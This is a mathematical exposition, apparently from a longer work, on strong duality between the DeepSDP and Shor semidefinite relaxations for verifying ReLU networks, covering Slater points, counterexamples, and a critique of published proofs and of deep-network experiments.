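The usual condition for equality is that a program has a strictly feasible point, called a Slater point. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if tᵀMt > 0 for every nonzero vector t, and it stays positive definite under small enough changes to its entries. A Slater point of the Shor relaxation is a positive definite G that satisfies all the equations and makes every inequality strict. A Slater point of DeepSDP is a number d and a set of multipliers, with all γⱼ, νᵢ and ηᵢ positive, that make the slack matrix M positive definite. Requiring these multipliers to be positive rather than nonnegative never prevents a Slater point from existing, because any that are zero can be raised slightly while M stays positive definite.

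A Slater point in one of the two programs is enough:

- If DeepSDP has a Slater point and the Shor relaxation has a feasible matrix, the bounds are equal and finite, and some feasible G attains the Shor bound.
- If the Shor relaxation has a Slater point and its bound is finite, the bounds are equal, and some choice of multipliers attains the DeepSDP bound.

A program attains its bound when a feasible point reaches it exactly, rather than only approaching it. A Slater point in one program guarantees that the other program has an optimal solution, but does not guarantee that the first program has one.

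*Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (Josz and Henrion, 2014) gives the equality as a classical lemma that needs a Slater point in only one of the two programs. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a two-sided version, which states that if both programs have Slater points, both have optimal solutions and the same optimal value. The one-sided version is more useful here because the Shor relaxation of a network may have no Slater point.

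The first case has a fairly short proof. For each positive semidefinite G, write down the list of numbers

> ⟨C, G⟩, G₁₁, ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩, ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩, ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩, ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩

for all j and i. Let K be the set of all these lists, together with every list that we can get from them by lowering the entries for C, Bⱼ, Sᵢ and Tᵢ. The set K is convex. It contains the list (p, 1, 0, …, 0) exactly when some feasible G has an objective value of at least p.

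The Slater point of DeepSDP makes K closed, meaning that K contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its lists. To prove this, take d and the multipliers from the Slater point. Multiply the list's entry G₁₁ by d and its other entries by −1, −γⱼ, −λᵢ, −νᵢ and −ηᵢ, then add the results. The sum is ⟨M, G⟩ plus a positive multiple of each amount of lowering, and it stays bounded along a convergent sequence of lists. Since M is positive definite, ⟨M, G⟩ is at least a positive constant times the sum of G's diagonal entries, so the matrices G and the amounts of lowering also stay bounded. Some subsequence of them therefore converges, and its limit produces the limiting list.

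The Shor bound is finite by weak duality. K contains (p, 1, 0, …, 0) for every p below the bound, so it also contains the list with p equal to the bound, which means the bound is attained.

For equality, take any p above the Shor bound. The list (p, 1, 0, …, 0) is now outside K, and a hyperplane separates a closed convex set from any point outside it. The hyperplane supplies a weight m for the first entry, −d for the second, and γⱼ, λᵢ, νᵢ and ηᵢ for the rest. The weighted total is at most 0 on all of K, while at the outside point it is mp − d, which is positive. The weights m, γⱼ, νᵢ and ηᵢ can't be negative, because K allows unlimited lowering of their entries. A total of at most 0 for every G means that

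> dE − mC − Σⱼ γⱼBⱼ − Σᵢ (λᵢRᵢ + νᵢSᵢ + ηᵢTᵢ) is positive semidefinite.

If m is positive, dividing by m gives a feasible solution of DeepSDP with the bound d/m, which is below p. If m were 0, d would be negative, and any feasible G would give a total of at least −d > 0, which is impossible on K. DeepSDP can therefore certify every p above the Shor bound, so the two bounds are equal.

### Why convexity is not enough

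DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation are both convex, but convexity alone does not make their values agree. The following problem has a gap:

> minimise w² subject to x² ≤ 0 and w² + 2xy ≥ 1.

The problem is a general QCQP and does not describe a ReLU network. Since it is a minimisation, the Shor relaxation and its dual both give lower bounds, and the dual value is at most the Shor value.

The first constraint forces x = 0, so the true minimum is 1. In the lifted program, the same constraint forces the diagonal entry for x² to be 0. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so the entry for xy is also 0. The second constraint then requires the entry for w² to be at least 1. The Shor value is therefore 1, and the relaxation is exact.

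For the dual, put multipliers θ₁ ≥ 0 and θ₂ ≥ 0 on the two constraints. The Lagrangian is

> w² + θ₁x² − θ₂(w² + 2xy − 1) = θ₂ + (1 − θ₂)w² + θ₁x² − 2θ₂xy.

If θ₂ is positive, setting x = 1 and letting y grow sends this expression to minus infinity, however large θ₁ is. A finite bound requires θ₂ = 0, which leaves w² + θ₁x², whose minimum is 0. The dual value is therefore 0, and the duality gap is 1.

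The gap appears because relaxing the first constraint even slightly lowers the Shor value from 1 to 0. If x² ≤ 0 becomes x² ≤ ε for some ε > 0, the lifted matrix can have ε in the entry for x², 1/(4ε) in the entry for y² and ½ in the entry for xy. The second constraint then holds with w² = 0, so the Shor value is 0. The dual value is already 0 under the original constraint.

This can happen only because nothing limits y². Add the constraint y² ≤ R² for some positive R, with a multiplier θ₃ ≥ 0. The true minimum and the Shor value are still 1, but the Lagrangian gains the term θ₃(y² − R²). Choosing θ₂ = 1 and θ₃ = 1/θ₁ turns it into

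> 1 − R²/θ₁ + (θ₁x − y)²/θ₁,

which certifies the lower bound 1 − R²/θ₁. With R = 10 and θ₁ = 10,000, the bound is 0.99. Letting θ₁ grow lifts the dual value to 1, and the gap closes.

No multipliers certify a bound of exactly 1. The coefficient 1 − θ₂ of w² can't be negative, so θ₂ is at most 1, and the certified bound is at most θ₂ − θ₃R². A bound of 1 would need θ₂ = 1 and θ₃ = 0, which brings back the original problem with large y. This agrees with the one-sided theorem, because the enlarged dual has a Slater point, for example with θ₁ = θ₃ = 1, θ₂ = ½ and a low enough bound. A Slater point there guarantees that the two bounds are equal and that the Shor relaxation has an optimal solution, but not that optimal multipliers exist.

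A gap can also occur when the feasible set is bounded. Josz and Henrion quote an example by Schweighofer, which minimises x₁x₂ subject to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 0. The Shor value is 0 and the dual value is minus infinity. The bounds on x₁ are linear, so no multiplier adds an x₁² term to the Lagrangian, and without that term x₁x₂ makes the Lagrangian unbounded below. If we write the same interval as 1 − x₁² ≥ 0, a multiplier θ > 0 on this constraint and 1/(4θ) on x₂² ≤ 0 certify the bound −θ. This bound approaches 0 as θ shrinks, so the gap disappears.

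Josz and Henrion prove a general theorem about this remedy for Lasserre's hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite relaxations for optimisation problems with polynomial objectives and constraints. For a QCQP, the first of these is the Shor relaxation. If the feasible set is nonempty and the constraints include a ball around the origin, R² − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0, every relaxation in the hierarchy has the same value as its dual. This holds even if the ball constraint is already implied by the others, and even if the feasible set has no interior, like the segment in Schweighofer's example. Josz and Henrion recommend always adding the ball constraint, and scaling the variables to fit in the unit ball to avoid numerical trouble.

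One way to follow this advice is to add a ball constraint on all the inputs and neuron values. For the usual input sets, though, DeepSDP's existing constraints have the same effect.

### Bounded boxes and balls

When the input set is a nonempty bounded box or ball, DeepSDP has a Slater point. The proof constructs one by choosing the multipliers λᵢ layer by layer, starting from the last.

Give all the neurons in hidden layer k the same multiplier αₖ, and give every box constraint the same multiplier γ. For a ball, use μ in place of γ. The quadratic terms of d − L(x, y) are then

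> Q = γ‖x⁰‖² + Σₖ αₖ(‖xᵏ‖² − xᵏ·Wᵏ⁻¹xᵏ⁻¹), with k from 1 to L.

The multipliers νᵢ and ηᵢ, the biases and the objective affect only the linear and constant terms. We need to make Q positive unless the inputs and neuron values are all zero. The squared terms increase Q, but the products between neighbouring layers may be negative.

Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Since 2u·w ≤ ‖u‖² + ‖w‖² for any two vectors, each product satisfies

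> xᵏ·Wᵏ⁻¹xᵏ⁻¹ ≤ ½‖xᵏ‖² + ½‖Wᵏ⁻¹‖²‖xᵏ⁻¹‖².

Half of each layer's own square therefore pays for part of the product, and the previous layer has to pay for the rest. Substituting this into Q and collecting the terms for each layer gives

> Q ≥ (γ − ½α₁‖W⁰‖²)‖x⁰‖² + ½Σₖ (αₖ − αₖ₊₁‖Wᵏ‖²)‖xᵏ‖² + ½α_L‖xᴸ‖²,

where the sum now runs from k = 1 to L − 1. Every coefficient is positive if we choose

> α_L = 1, then αₖ > αₖ₊₁‖Wᵏ‖² for k = L − 1, …, 1, and finally γ > α₁‖W⁰‖².

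Each condition involves only the multiplier of the next layer, so working backwards from the last layer always succeeds.

It remains to choose d. Set every νᵢ and ηᵢ to 1, collect the inputs and neuron values in a vector u, and write Q = uᵀHu, where H is now positive definite. The remaining terms are linear in u or constant, so

> d − L(x, y) = uᵀHu + 2q·u + r + d

for some fixed vector q and number r. Completing the square shows that the minimum over u is d + r − qᵀH⁻¹q. If d is large enough to make this positive, the whole slack matrix is positive definite. These multipliers and this d are a Slater point.

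The Shor relaxation is feasible too, because any allowed input x gives the feasible matrix vvᵀ. The one-sided theorem therefore shows that, for a nonempty bounded box or ball, the DeepSDP bound equals the Shor bound, both are finite, and some matrix G attains the Shor bound. This holds for any weights, any number of layers and any vector c. DeepSDP can therefore certify every safety limit strictly above the Shor bound, although the proof does not show that DeepSDP has optimal multipliers.

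The following network has one input between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers with one neuron each:

> y₁ = max(0, 2x), y₂ = max(0, 3y₁), f(x) = y₂.

Its true maximum is 6, at x = 1. Start with α₂ = 1. The next condition is α₁ > 9, so take α₁ = 10. The condition on γ would give γ > 40, but the coefficient of ‖x⁰‖² is already positive when γ > 20, so take γ = 21. The quadratic terms are

> 21x² + 10(y₁² − 2xy₁) + (y₂² − 3y₁y₂),

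and their matrix has rows (21, −10, 0), (−10, 10, −1.5) and (0, −1.5, 1). The determinants of its top-left blocks are 21, 110 and 62.75, all positive, so it is positive definite. With ν = η = 0 for both neurons, completing the square shows that any d above about 21.44 makes the slack matrix positive definite. For d = 22 it stays positive definite if we raise ν and η slightly above zero, which completes the Slater point.

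A Slater point doesn't need to give a bound close to the maximum, so it doesn't matter that this one gives 22 when the maximum is 6. Its existence proves that the best DeepSDP bound equals the Shor bound, which is easy to find here. The lifted ReLU equation gives E[y²] = E[yz], where z is the neuron's pre-activation, and for a positive semidefinite G the square of E[yz] is at most E[y²]E[z²]. So E[y²] ≤ E[z²]. For the two neurons, this gives E[y₁²] ≤ 4E[x²] ≤ 4 and E[y₂²] ≤ 9E[y₁²] ≤ 36. The first-row entry for y₂ is then at most 6, and the input x = 1 reaches it. The Shor bound is therefore 6, and so is the best DeepSDP bound, although we haven't looked for the multipliers that prove it.

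In deep networks, the multipliers in this construction can be very large. If a network has ten hidden layers and all the matrices connecting them have spectral norm 2, then α₁ must exceed 4⁹ = 262,144 when α₁₀ = 1. The two bounds are still mathematically equal, but solvers work with rounded numbers, and this kind of proof does not show how accurately they can compute either bound.

### Extra constraints and a second proof

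Verifiers often add constraints such as activation bounds or repeated-nonlinearity constraints. If both programs get the same additions, their bounds remain equal. The new constraints hold whenever the network runs on an allowed input, so vvᵀ is still feasible for the Shor relaxation. In DeepSDP, the slack matrix stays positive definite if the new multipliers are set to tiny positive values, or to zero for equations. The additions may lower the common bound, but they cannot create a duality gap.

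The construction also works for the version of DeepSDP that requires every λᵢ to be nonnegative, because all the αₖ are positive. That version therefore gives the same bound as its dual, the Shor relaxation with the inequality yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0.

If every neuron has activation bounds in quadratic form, the multipliers don't have to be chosen layer by layer. Large multipliers on the input constraints and all the activation bounds make the diagonal entries of M for the inputs and neurons as large as needed, without changing the entries that link neurons. For any fixed λ, the matrix of quadratic terms therefore becomes positive definite, and a suitable d then makes all of M positive definite.

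There is another proof of equality that begins with the Shor relaxation. Ueda and colleagues consider a box whose centre is x̄ and whose sides all have length 2ρ. They show that the sum of G's diagonal entries for layer i is at most Tᵢ, where

> T₀ = (‖x̄‖ + ρ√n₀)² and Tᵢ₊₁ = (1 + Tᵢ)‖W̃ᵢ‖².

Here W̃ᵢ is the weight matrix with the bias vector attached as an extra column, and ‖W̃ᵢ‖² is the sum of its squared entries. As in the two-neuron example, the recursion uses the fact that a neuron's second moment can't exceed that of its pre-activation. For that network, it gives limits of 8 and 81 on E[y₁²] and E[y₂²]. The direct calculation gave 4 and 36 because it could ignore the biases, which are zero.

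The diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix bound all its other entries, so the feasible set of the Shor relaxation is bounded. It is also closed and nonempty, so the set of optimal matrices is nonempty and bounded. Josz and Henrion quote a lemma by Trnovská that this holds exactly when the relaxation is feasible and its dual has a Slater point. The recursion and the lemma therefore imply that DeepSDP has a Slater point for every bounded box of this kind, at any depth. Unlike the layer-by-layer construction, they don't give the multipliers explicitly.

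Both proofs use the fact that, with the multipliers from the construction, the weighted sum of the input and ReLU constraints describes an ellipsoid containing every run of the network on an allowed input. This ellipsoid replaces Josz and Henrion's ball, so a box on the inputs is enough and the neurons need no separate limits.

### Polytopes

The same argument extends to a nonempty bounded polytope Hx ≤ h if the constraints are products of its inequalities, which is how Fazlyab and colleagues encode polytopes. Let Hᵢ be row i of H, and let sᵢ = hᵢ − Hᵢ·x be the slack in inequality i. The constraints are sᵢsⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair i < j, each with its own nonnegative multiplier.

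In place of γ‖x⁰‖², we need a weighted sum of these products whose quadratic part is negative for every x ≠ 0. Because the polytope is bounded, there is no nonzero direction r with Hᵢ·r ≤ 0 for all i, since moving in such a direction would never leave the polytope. Stiemke's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, then provides positive weights ωᵢ for which the weighted sum of the rows, Σᵢ ωᵢHᵢ, is zero. Use ωᵢωⱼ as the multiplier on sᵢsⱼ. The quadratic part of the sum is

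> Σ_{i<j} ωᵢωⱼ(Hᵢ·x)(Hⱼ·x) = ½(Σᵢ ωᵢHᵢ·x)² − ½Σᵢ ωᵢ²(Hᵢ·x)² = −½Σᵢ ωᵢ²(Hᵢ·x)².

The choice of weights makes the first square vanish. The remainder is negative unless Hᵢ·x = 0 for every i, which for a bounded polytope happens only at x = 0. Multiplying all the ωᵢωⱼ by a large enough number makes the remainder as negative as the first hidden layer requires. The rest of the proof is the same as for a box, so the two bounds are again equal and the Shor relaxation attains its bound.

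For example, the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 has rows (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), which add up to zero, so all three weights can be 1. The sum of the products is

> x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂.

The points where this is nonnegative form an ellipse whose boundary passes through the triangle's three corners. The products therefore bound the squares of both inputs from above, which the three linear inequalities do not.

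The weights also show that the product constraints exclude every point outside a bounded polytope. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the encoding is exact if no point violates every inequality strictly. Bounded polytopes always meet this condition. The sum Σᵢ ωᵢsᵢ is the same at every x because the terms in x cancel, and it is nonnegative because the slacks are nonnegative inside the polytope. So if one slack is negative at some point, another must be positive there, and their product violates a constraint.

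### When the constraints do not limit the squares

If the input constraints are all linear, both bounds can be infinite even when the input set is bounded. For f(x) = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but both programs return plus infinity when the interval is described only by 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0.

In DeepSDP, the multipliers on the two linear constraints appear only in the first row and column of the slack matrix. The diagonal entry for x² is therefore 0, so every entry in its row must be 0 too, including −½λ. Hence λ = 0. But λ is also the diagonal entry for y², so every entry in the row for y must be 0 as well. One of those entries is −½(1 + ν + η), which is at most −½ because ν and η are nonnegative, so no multipliers are feasible and the DeepSDP bound is infinite.

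For the Shor relaxation, choose any t > 0 and consider this matrix:

| G | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | t |
| x | 0 | 4t² | 2t² |
| y | t | 2t² | 2t² |

This matrix is the average of vvᵀ over two runs of the network, one at x = 2t with output 2t and one at x = −2t with output 0. It is therefore positive semidefinite and satisfies the ReLU constraints. When t is large, both inputs are far outside the interval, but the matrix is still feasible because the linear constraints apply only to the average input, which is 0. The objective value is t, which can be as large as we like.

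The two bounds agree in this example only because both are useless. Imposing (x + 1)(1 − x) ≥ 0, either in place of the linear constraints or alongside them, limits E[x²] to 1 and lowers both bounds to the true maximum of 1.

If the input set itself is unbounded, no valid constraints can give DeepSDP a Slater point. Suppose there were one, and let m > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of its slack matrix. Evaluating the slack matrix on a run of the network at an allowed input x would give

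> d − c·f(x) ≥ m‖v‖² ≥ m‖x‖².

The output c·f(x) would then fall at least as fast as −m‖x‖² as ‖x‖ grows within the input set. A ReLU network has finitely many affine pieces, so its output changes at most linearly in ‖x‖, and the inequality fails once ‖x‖ is large enough.

The proof therefore doesn't guarantee equality for unbounded inputs, but the bounds can still be equal. For example, both are 0 for f(x) = −max(0, x) on the whole real line. A finite Shor bound and a Slater point of the Shor relaxation would together also rule out a gap, but these conditions have to be checked for each problem.

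### How published work justifies the equality

Several papers on network verification switch between a semidefinite relaxation and its dual, treating their optimal values as equal. Their reasons vary, and some are not enough to establish equality.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, solve a dual problem and state that its optimal value equals that of the semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues. In their proof, they infer strong duality from the relaxation's convexity, which does not guarantee it, as the three-variable example shows. Their conclusion still holds because they assume precomputed lower and upper limits on the inputs and on every neuron. After they rescale the inputs and neuron values to lie between −1 and 1, the constraints keep every diagonal entry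 of the lifted matrix at or below 1. Large multipliers on those limits give the dual a Slater point, as with the activation bounds above.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extend Lagrangian duality to networks with random weights or inputs, using multipliers that are functions of a layer's values instead of fixed numbers. They report that if these functions are quadratic and the layers are grouped in a particular way, the resulting problem is equivalent to the Lagrangian dual of the relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues. Because this equivalence is between two dual problems, strong duality is still needed to reach the value of the relaxation itself. They assume that the inputs lie in a box and that each layer maps its own box into a known box for the next layer. Adding these boxes to the relaxation as quadratic constraints gives the dual a Slater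 point, which ensures strong duality.

Azuma and colleagues are more explicit that the two values can differ. They rely on a lemma that assumes both programs have optimal solutions and the set of optimal solutions of DeepSDP is bounded. These conditions are sufficient for equality but stricter than necessary. If a feasible Shor relaxation has no Slater point, a separation argument like the one above yields a nonzero set of multipliers that we can add to any DeepSDP solution any number of times without raising d. The optimal set of DeepSDP is then either empty or unbounded. The lemma therefore applies only when the Shor relaxation has a Slater point, which equality does not require when the inputs are bounded.

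The paper's theorem on networks with one hidden layer and a ball as the input set changes the second condition. To conclude that DeepSDP gives the exact value, the theorem requires the whole feasible set of DeepSDP to be bounded, whereas the lemma requires this only of the set of optimal solutions. A nonempty feasible set is always unbounded. If d and some multipliers are feasible, the same multipliers are feasible with any larger d, because raising d only adds a positive number to the corner of the slack matrix. In the paper's minimisation form, the same happens when d decreases. The theorem also assumes that DeepSDP has an optimal solution, so the feasible set cannot be empty, and the conditions as written can never hold together. The intended condition was probably the lemma's, that the set of optimal solutions is bounded.

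The theorem needs neither version of the condition for the duality gap to be zero. A ball is bounded, so the layer-by-layer construction gives a Slater point of DeepSDP and the two bounds are equal, even if no multipliers attain the DeepSDP bound. The theorem also states that the Shor relaxation has a rank-one solution and so equals the true value. Strong duality can't establish this, because it concerns the relaxation gap.

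## When the best multipliers do not exist

When the input set is a nonempty bounded box, ball or polytope, DeepSDP can certify every limit d above the Shor bound. It may be unable to certify the Shor bound itself, because the multipliers may have to become arbitrarily large as d approaches that bound. This cannot happen if the Shor relaxation has a Slater point.

### What a Slater point of the Shor relaxation adds

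Let G be a Slater point of the Shor relaxation, with smallest eigenvalue m > 0. Take any feasible solution of DeepSDP whose bound d is at most some number d₀. The identity behind weak duality gives

> d₀ − ⟨C, G⟩ ≥ ⟨M, G⟩ + Σⱼ γⱼ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ + Σᵢ [νᵢ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ + ηᵢ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩].

No term on the right is negative, so none can exceed the left-hand side. Since ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ is positive, γⱼ is at most (d₀ − ⟨C, G⟩)/⟨Bⱼ, G⟩, and the same argument bounds νᵢ and ηᵢ. ⟨M, G⟩ is at least m times the sum of M's diagonal entries, so that sum is at most (d₀ − ⟨C, G⟩)/m. This bounds λᵢ, which is the diagonal entry of M for yᵢ².

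The feasible points of DeepSDP with d ≤ d₀ therefore form a closed and bounded set, and d has a minimum on it. So DeepSDP attains its bound, and its optimal multipliers form a bounded set. The limits on the multipliers also depend on m, so if every Slater point has a tiny smallest eigenvalue, this argument still allows very large multipliers.

### Finding a Slater point

Running the network on several allowed inputs can give a Slater point. For each run, let v = (1, x, y), and let G be the average of the matrices vvᵀ. Every ReLU equation holds in each run, so it holds for G. For any vector w, wᵀGw is the average of (w·v)², which is zero only if w is perpendicular to every v. G is therefore positive definite exactly when the vectors v span the whole space, which takes at least 1 + n₀ + n inputs.

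Vectors that span the space also make the linear ReLU constraints strict. If neuron i were active in every run, all the vectors v would satisfy yᵢ − zᵢ = 0, and if it were never active, they would all satisfy yᵢ = 0. In either case they would lie in a hyperplane and could not span the space. Each neuron must therefore be active in some runs and inactive in others, which makes both yᵢ and yᵢ − zᵢ positive on average. Including one input strictly inside the box makes the box constraints strict too.

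For y = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 give the vectors (1, x, y) = (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which span ℝ³. The average of their outer products, G, has rows (1, 0, ⅓), (0, ⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its determinant is 1/27. The box constraint holds strictly because E[x²] = ⅔ is below 1.

A repeated-nonlinearity constraint for neurons i and j has the form

> (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − yᵢ + yⱼ) ≥ 0.

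If both neurons are active, the second factor is zero, and if both are inactive, the first is zero. If zᵢ > 0 and zⱼ < 0, the product is −yᵢzⱼ, which is positive. The average is therefore strict only if, for every pair in such a constraint, some input makes one neuron active and the other inactive.

The runs may not span the space even if every neuron is sometimes active and sometimes inactive. For example, y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x) always satisfy x = y₁ − y₂. But the Shor relaxation also contains matrices that don't come from runs, and with only the global ReLU constraints we can build a Slater point for almost any network.

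The construction uses the geometric picture from the single-neuron example, where the entries of G are dot products of vectors and a unit vector e stands for the constant 1. Start with the inputs. Place each xⱼ at the middle of its interval and represent it by xⱼe plus a short vector, with all these short vectors perpendicular to e and to one another. Then add the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. Let s be the vector for a neuron's pre-activation, so that z = s·e. Choose a unit vector g perpendicular to all the vectors so far, and represent the neuron's output by

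> q = ½s + ½|s|(cos θ · e + sin θ · g).

This q lies on the sphere that the lifted ReLU equation requires, and it gives y = ½z + ½|s| cos θ. If |s| is larger than |z|, a small enough positive angle θ makes y strictly larger than max(0, z). The part of q along g makes q linearly independent of the earlier vectors, so G stays positive definite. The values |s| and |z| are equal only if s is a multiple of e, which happens only if all the neuron's incoming weights are zero.

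So if the box has positive width in every direction and each neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight, the Shor relaxation with the global ReLU constraints has a Slater point for a network of any depth. Both programs then attain their common bound. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has a constant output, so we can replace it with that constant.

This applies to the earlier network with y₁ = max(0, 2x), y₂ = max(0, 3y₁) and x between −1 and 1, whose DeepSDP bound we found to be 6 without finding the multipliers. They are γ = 3, λ₁ = 3/2 and λ₂ = 1/6, with ν = η = 0 for both neurons, and they give the proof

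> 6 − y₂ = 3(1 − x²) + (3/2)y₁(2x − y₁) + (1/6)y₂(3y₁ − y₂) + 3(x − ½y₁)² + ¾(y₁ − ⅓y₂)² + (1/12)(y₂ − 6)².

Even a neuron that is never active can have a Slater point. For y = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 0, y is always 0. But the matrix with rows (1, −¼, 1/16), (−¼, 3/16, 1/16) and (1/16, 1/16, 1/16) is positive definite, satisfies the ReLU equation and satisfies every inequality strictly.

### A bound of zero that no multipliers certify

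Suppose a verifier has determined that this neuron never exceeds 0, and adds the activation bound in the usual quadratic form, y(0 − y) ≥ 0. In the Shor relaxation, this becomes E[y²] ≤ 0, so the diagonal entry of G for y² must be zero. Because G is positive semidefinite, the rest of that row must be zero too. The Shor bound falls from ⅛ to the true maximum of 0, but there is no longer a feasible G that is positive definite.

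In DeepSDP, the new constraint gets a multiplier τ ≥ 0, and the slack matrix becomes

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | ½(ν + γ) | −½(1 + ν + η) |
| x | ½(ν + γ) | γ | −½λ |
| y | −½(1 + ν + η) | −½λ | λ + τ |

For this matrix to be positive semidefinite, d(λ + τ) must be at least ¼(1 + ν + η)², which is at least ¼. No finite multipliers can satisfy this with d = 0. If all the multipliers except τ are zero, the condition is d ≥ 1/(4τ), and the proof of the lowest such bound is

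> 1/(4τ) − y = τ(−y²) + τ(y − 1/(2τ))².

As τ grows, the bound approaches 0, so the two programs have the same value. But certifying d = 0.01 this way requires τ = 25, and certifying d = 0.000001 requires τ = 250,000.

The Shor relaxation has a matching weakness. If rounding changes the constraint to −y² ≥ −ε for a small ε > 0, the Shor bound rises from 0 to about √ε, so an error of 10⁻¹² in the constraint moves the answer by about 10⁻⁶. This also shows that optimal multipliers don't exist. If some finite τ certified d = 0, the same multipliers would certify d = τε for the changed problem, which is below √ε when ε is small enough. If rounding instead gives −y² ≥ ε, no feasible matrix exists.

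Optimal multipliers do exist if the activation bound is written as −y ≥ 0. With multiplier 1 on this constraint and zero on everything else, the proof is 0 − y = 1·(−y), so DeepSDP certifies d = 0. There is still no Slater point, because y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 can't both hold strictly. A Slater point is therefore sufficient but not necessary for optimal multipliers to exist.

Fazlyab and colleagues describe a version of DeepSDP that has the same effect. If a preliminary calculation shows that a neuron is always inactive, they replace y ≥ 0 with y = 0 and let η take either sign. In the matrix above, η = −1 cancels the entry linking 1 and y, so d = 0 is feasible. Likewise, they let ν take either sign for neurons that are always active.

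The lack of optimal multipliers matters when a safety property holds with no margin. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 0 and the verifier uses the quadratic activation bound. The network is safe and the Shor bound is 0, but no multipliers certify y ≤ 0. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.001, τ = 250 would be enough. This rarely changes the result for image classifiers, because a score difference has to be negative throughout X, and if the Shor bound is negative, DeepSDP can also certify a negative upper bound. The multipliers may still be very large if that upper bound is close to the Shor bound.

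### Experiments on deep networks

Ueda and colleagues argue that deep networks lose their Slater points, an effect they call interior-point vanishing. They trained networks with 2 to 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). For each depth and dataset, they tested five networks on ten images each, giving 50 problems. They shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels so that they could run the solver SDPA-GMP with 512-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 64-bit.

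Their Shor relaxation included quadratic activation bounds on the hidden neurons. They computed the bounds with α-CROWN, a fast method that passes linear bounds through the network, and removed every neuron whose upper bound was zero. They then looked for a feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue was as large as possible, using slack variables to represent the inequalities. If the optimal value is positive, the relaxation has a Slater point.

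| Hidden layers | MNIST: solved | MNIST: average value | Fashion-MNIST: solved | Fashion-MNIST: average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.13 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 5.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 4.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.06 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.52 × 10⁻⁹ | 94% | 4.98 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | −2.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8.31 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | −6.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
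| 16 | 0% | −1.20 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | −9.35 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

"Solved" means that the solver finished with a guarantee of optimality. Ueda and colleagues say they average over solved problems only, yet they list a value for 16 layers, where the solver solved none. They conclude that the relaxation has no Slater point from ten layers on, and they attribute the negative values to numerical error.

They offer two explanations. One is that a neuron with an upper limit of zero forces its diagonal entry in G to zero, as in the example above, and that no cheap method can find and remove every inactive neuron. The other is an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue of any feasible G. With Tᵢ from the recursion in the previous section, that eigenvalue is at most

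> (1 + Tᵢ) × (the sum of the squares of the neuron's bias and incoming weights)

for every neuron fed by layer i. A single neuron with very small weights and bias can therefore keep the eigenvalue small.

They also tried five remedies:

- ε-SDP allows an error of 0.01 in each lifted ReLU equation.
- LeakySDP replaces the ReLU constraints with looser ones based on the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.
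- D-Scale divides each neuron's value by its upper limit.
- W-Scale rescales the weights so that no neuron has very small ones.
- B-Remove deletes the activation bounds on the hidden neurons and keeps only the input box.

For this comparison they used full-size MNIST images and ordinary-precision arithmetic, and counted a problem as solved if the primal and dual values came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The two older methods were SDP-IP, the relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, and LayerSDP, which adds linear constraints and exploits the layer structure. Every method solved at least 98% of the problems with up to six layers. The success rates for deeper networks were:

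| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Remove | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ε-SDP | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| D-Scale | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| LeakySDP | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| SDP-IP | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The existing methods failed on 41% of the problems, and the paper's main result is that the new methods solved 88% of those. The 88% comes from B-Remove alone, which failed on only 17 of the 350 problems, while SDP-IP failed on 144.

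The W-Scale result is harder to interpret because its formula, as printed, divides each layer's bias only by that layer's own factor, even though the earlier layers have already been rescaled. The rescaled network therefore computes a different function from the original unless the later layers' biases are zero.

Removing constraints can only loosen the Shor bound or leave it unchanged. Ueda and colleagues report that ε-SDP loosened the bound noticeably compared with LayerSDP, while B-Remove made little difference. They averaged only over problems that every method solved, and LayerSDP solved almost none with ten layers and none with more. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much B-Remove loosens the bound on the deep networks where it is most useful.

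### Has the interior really vanished?

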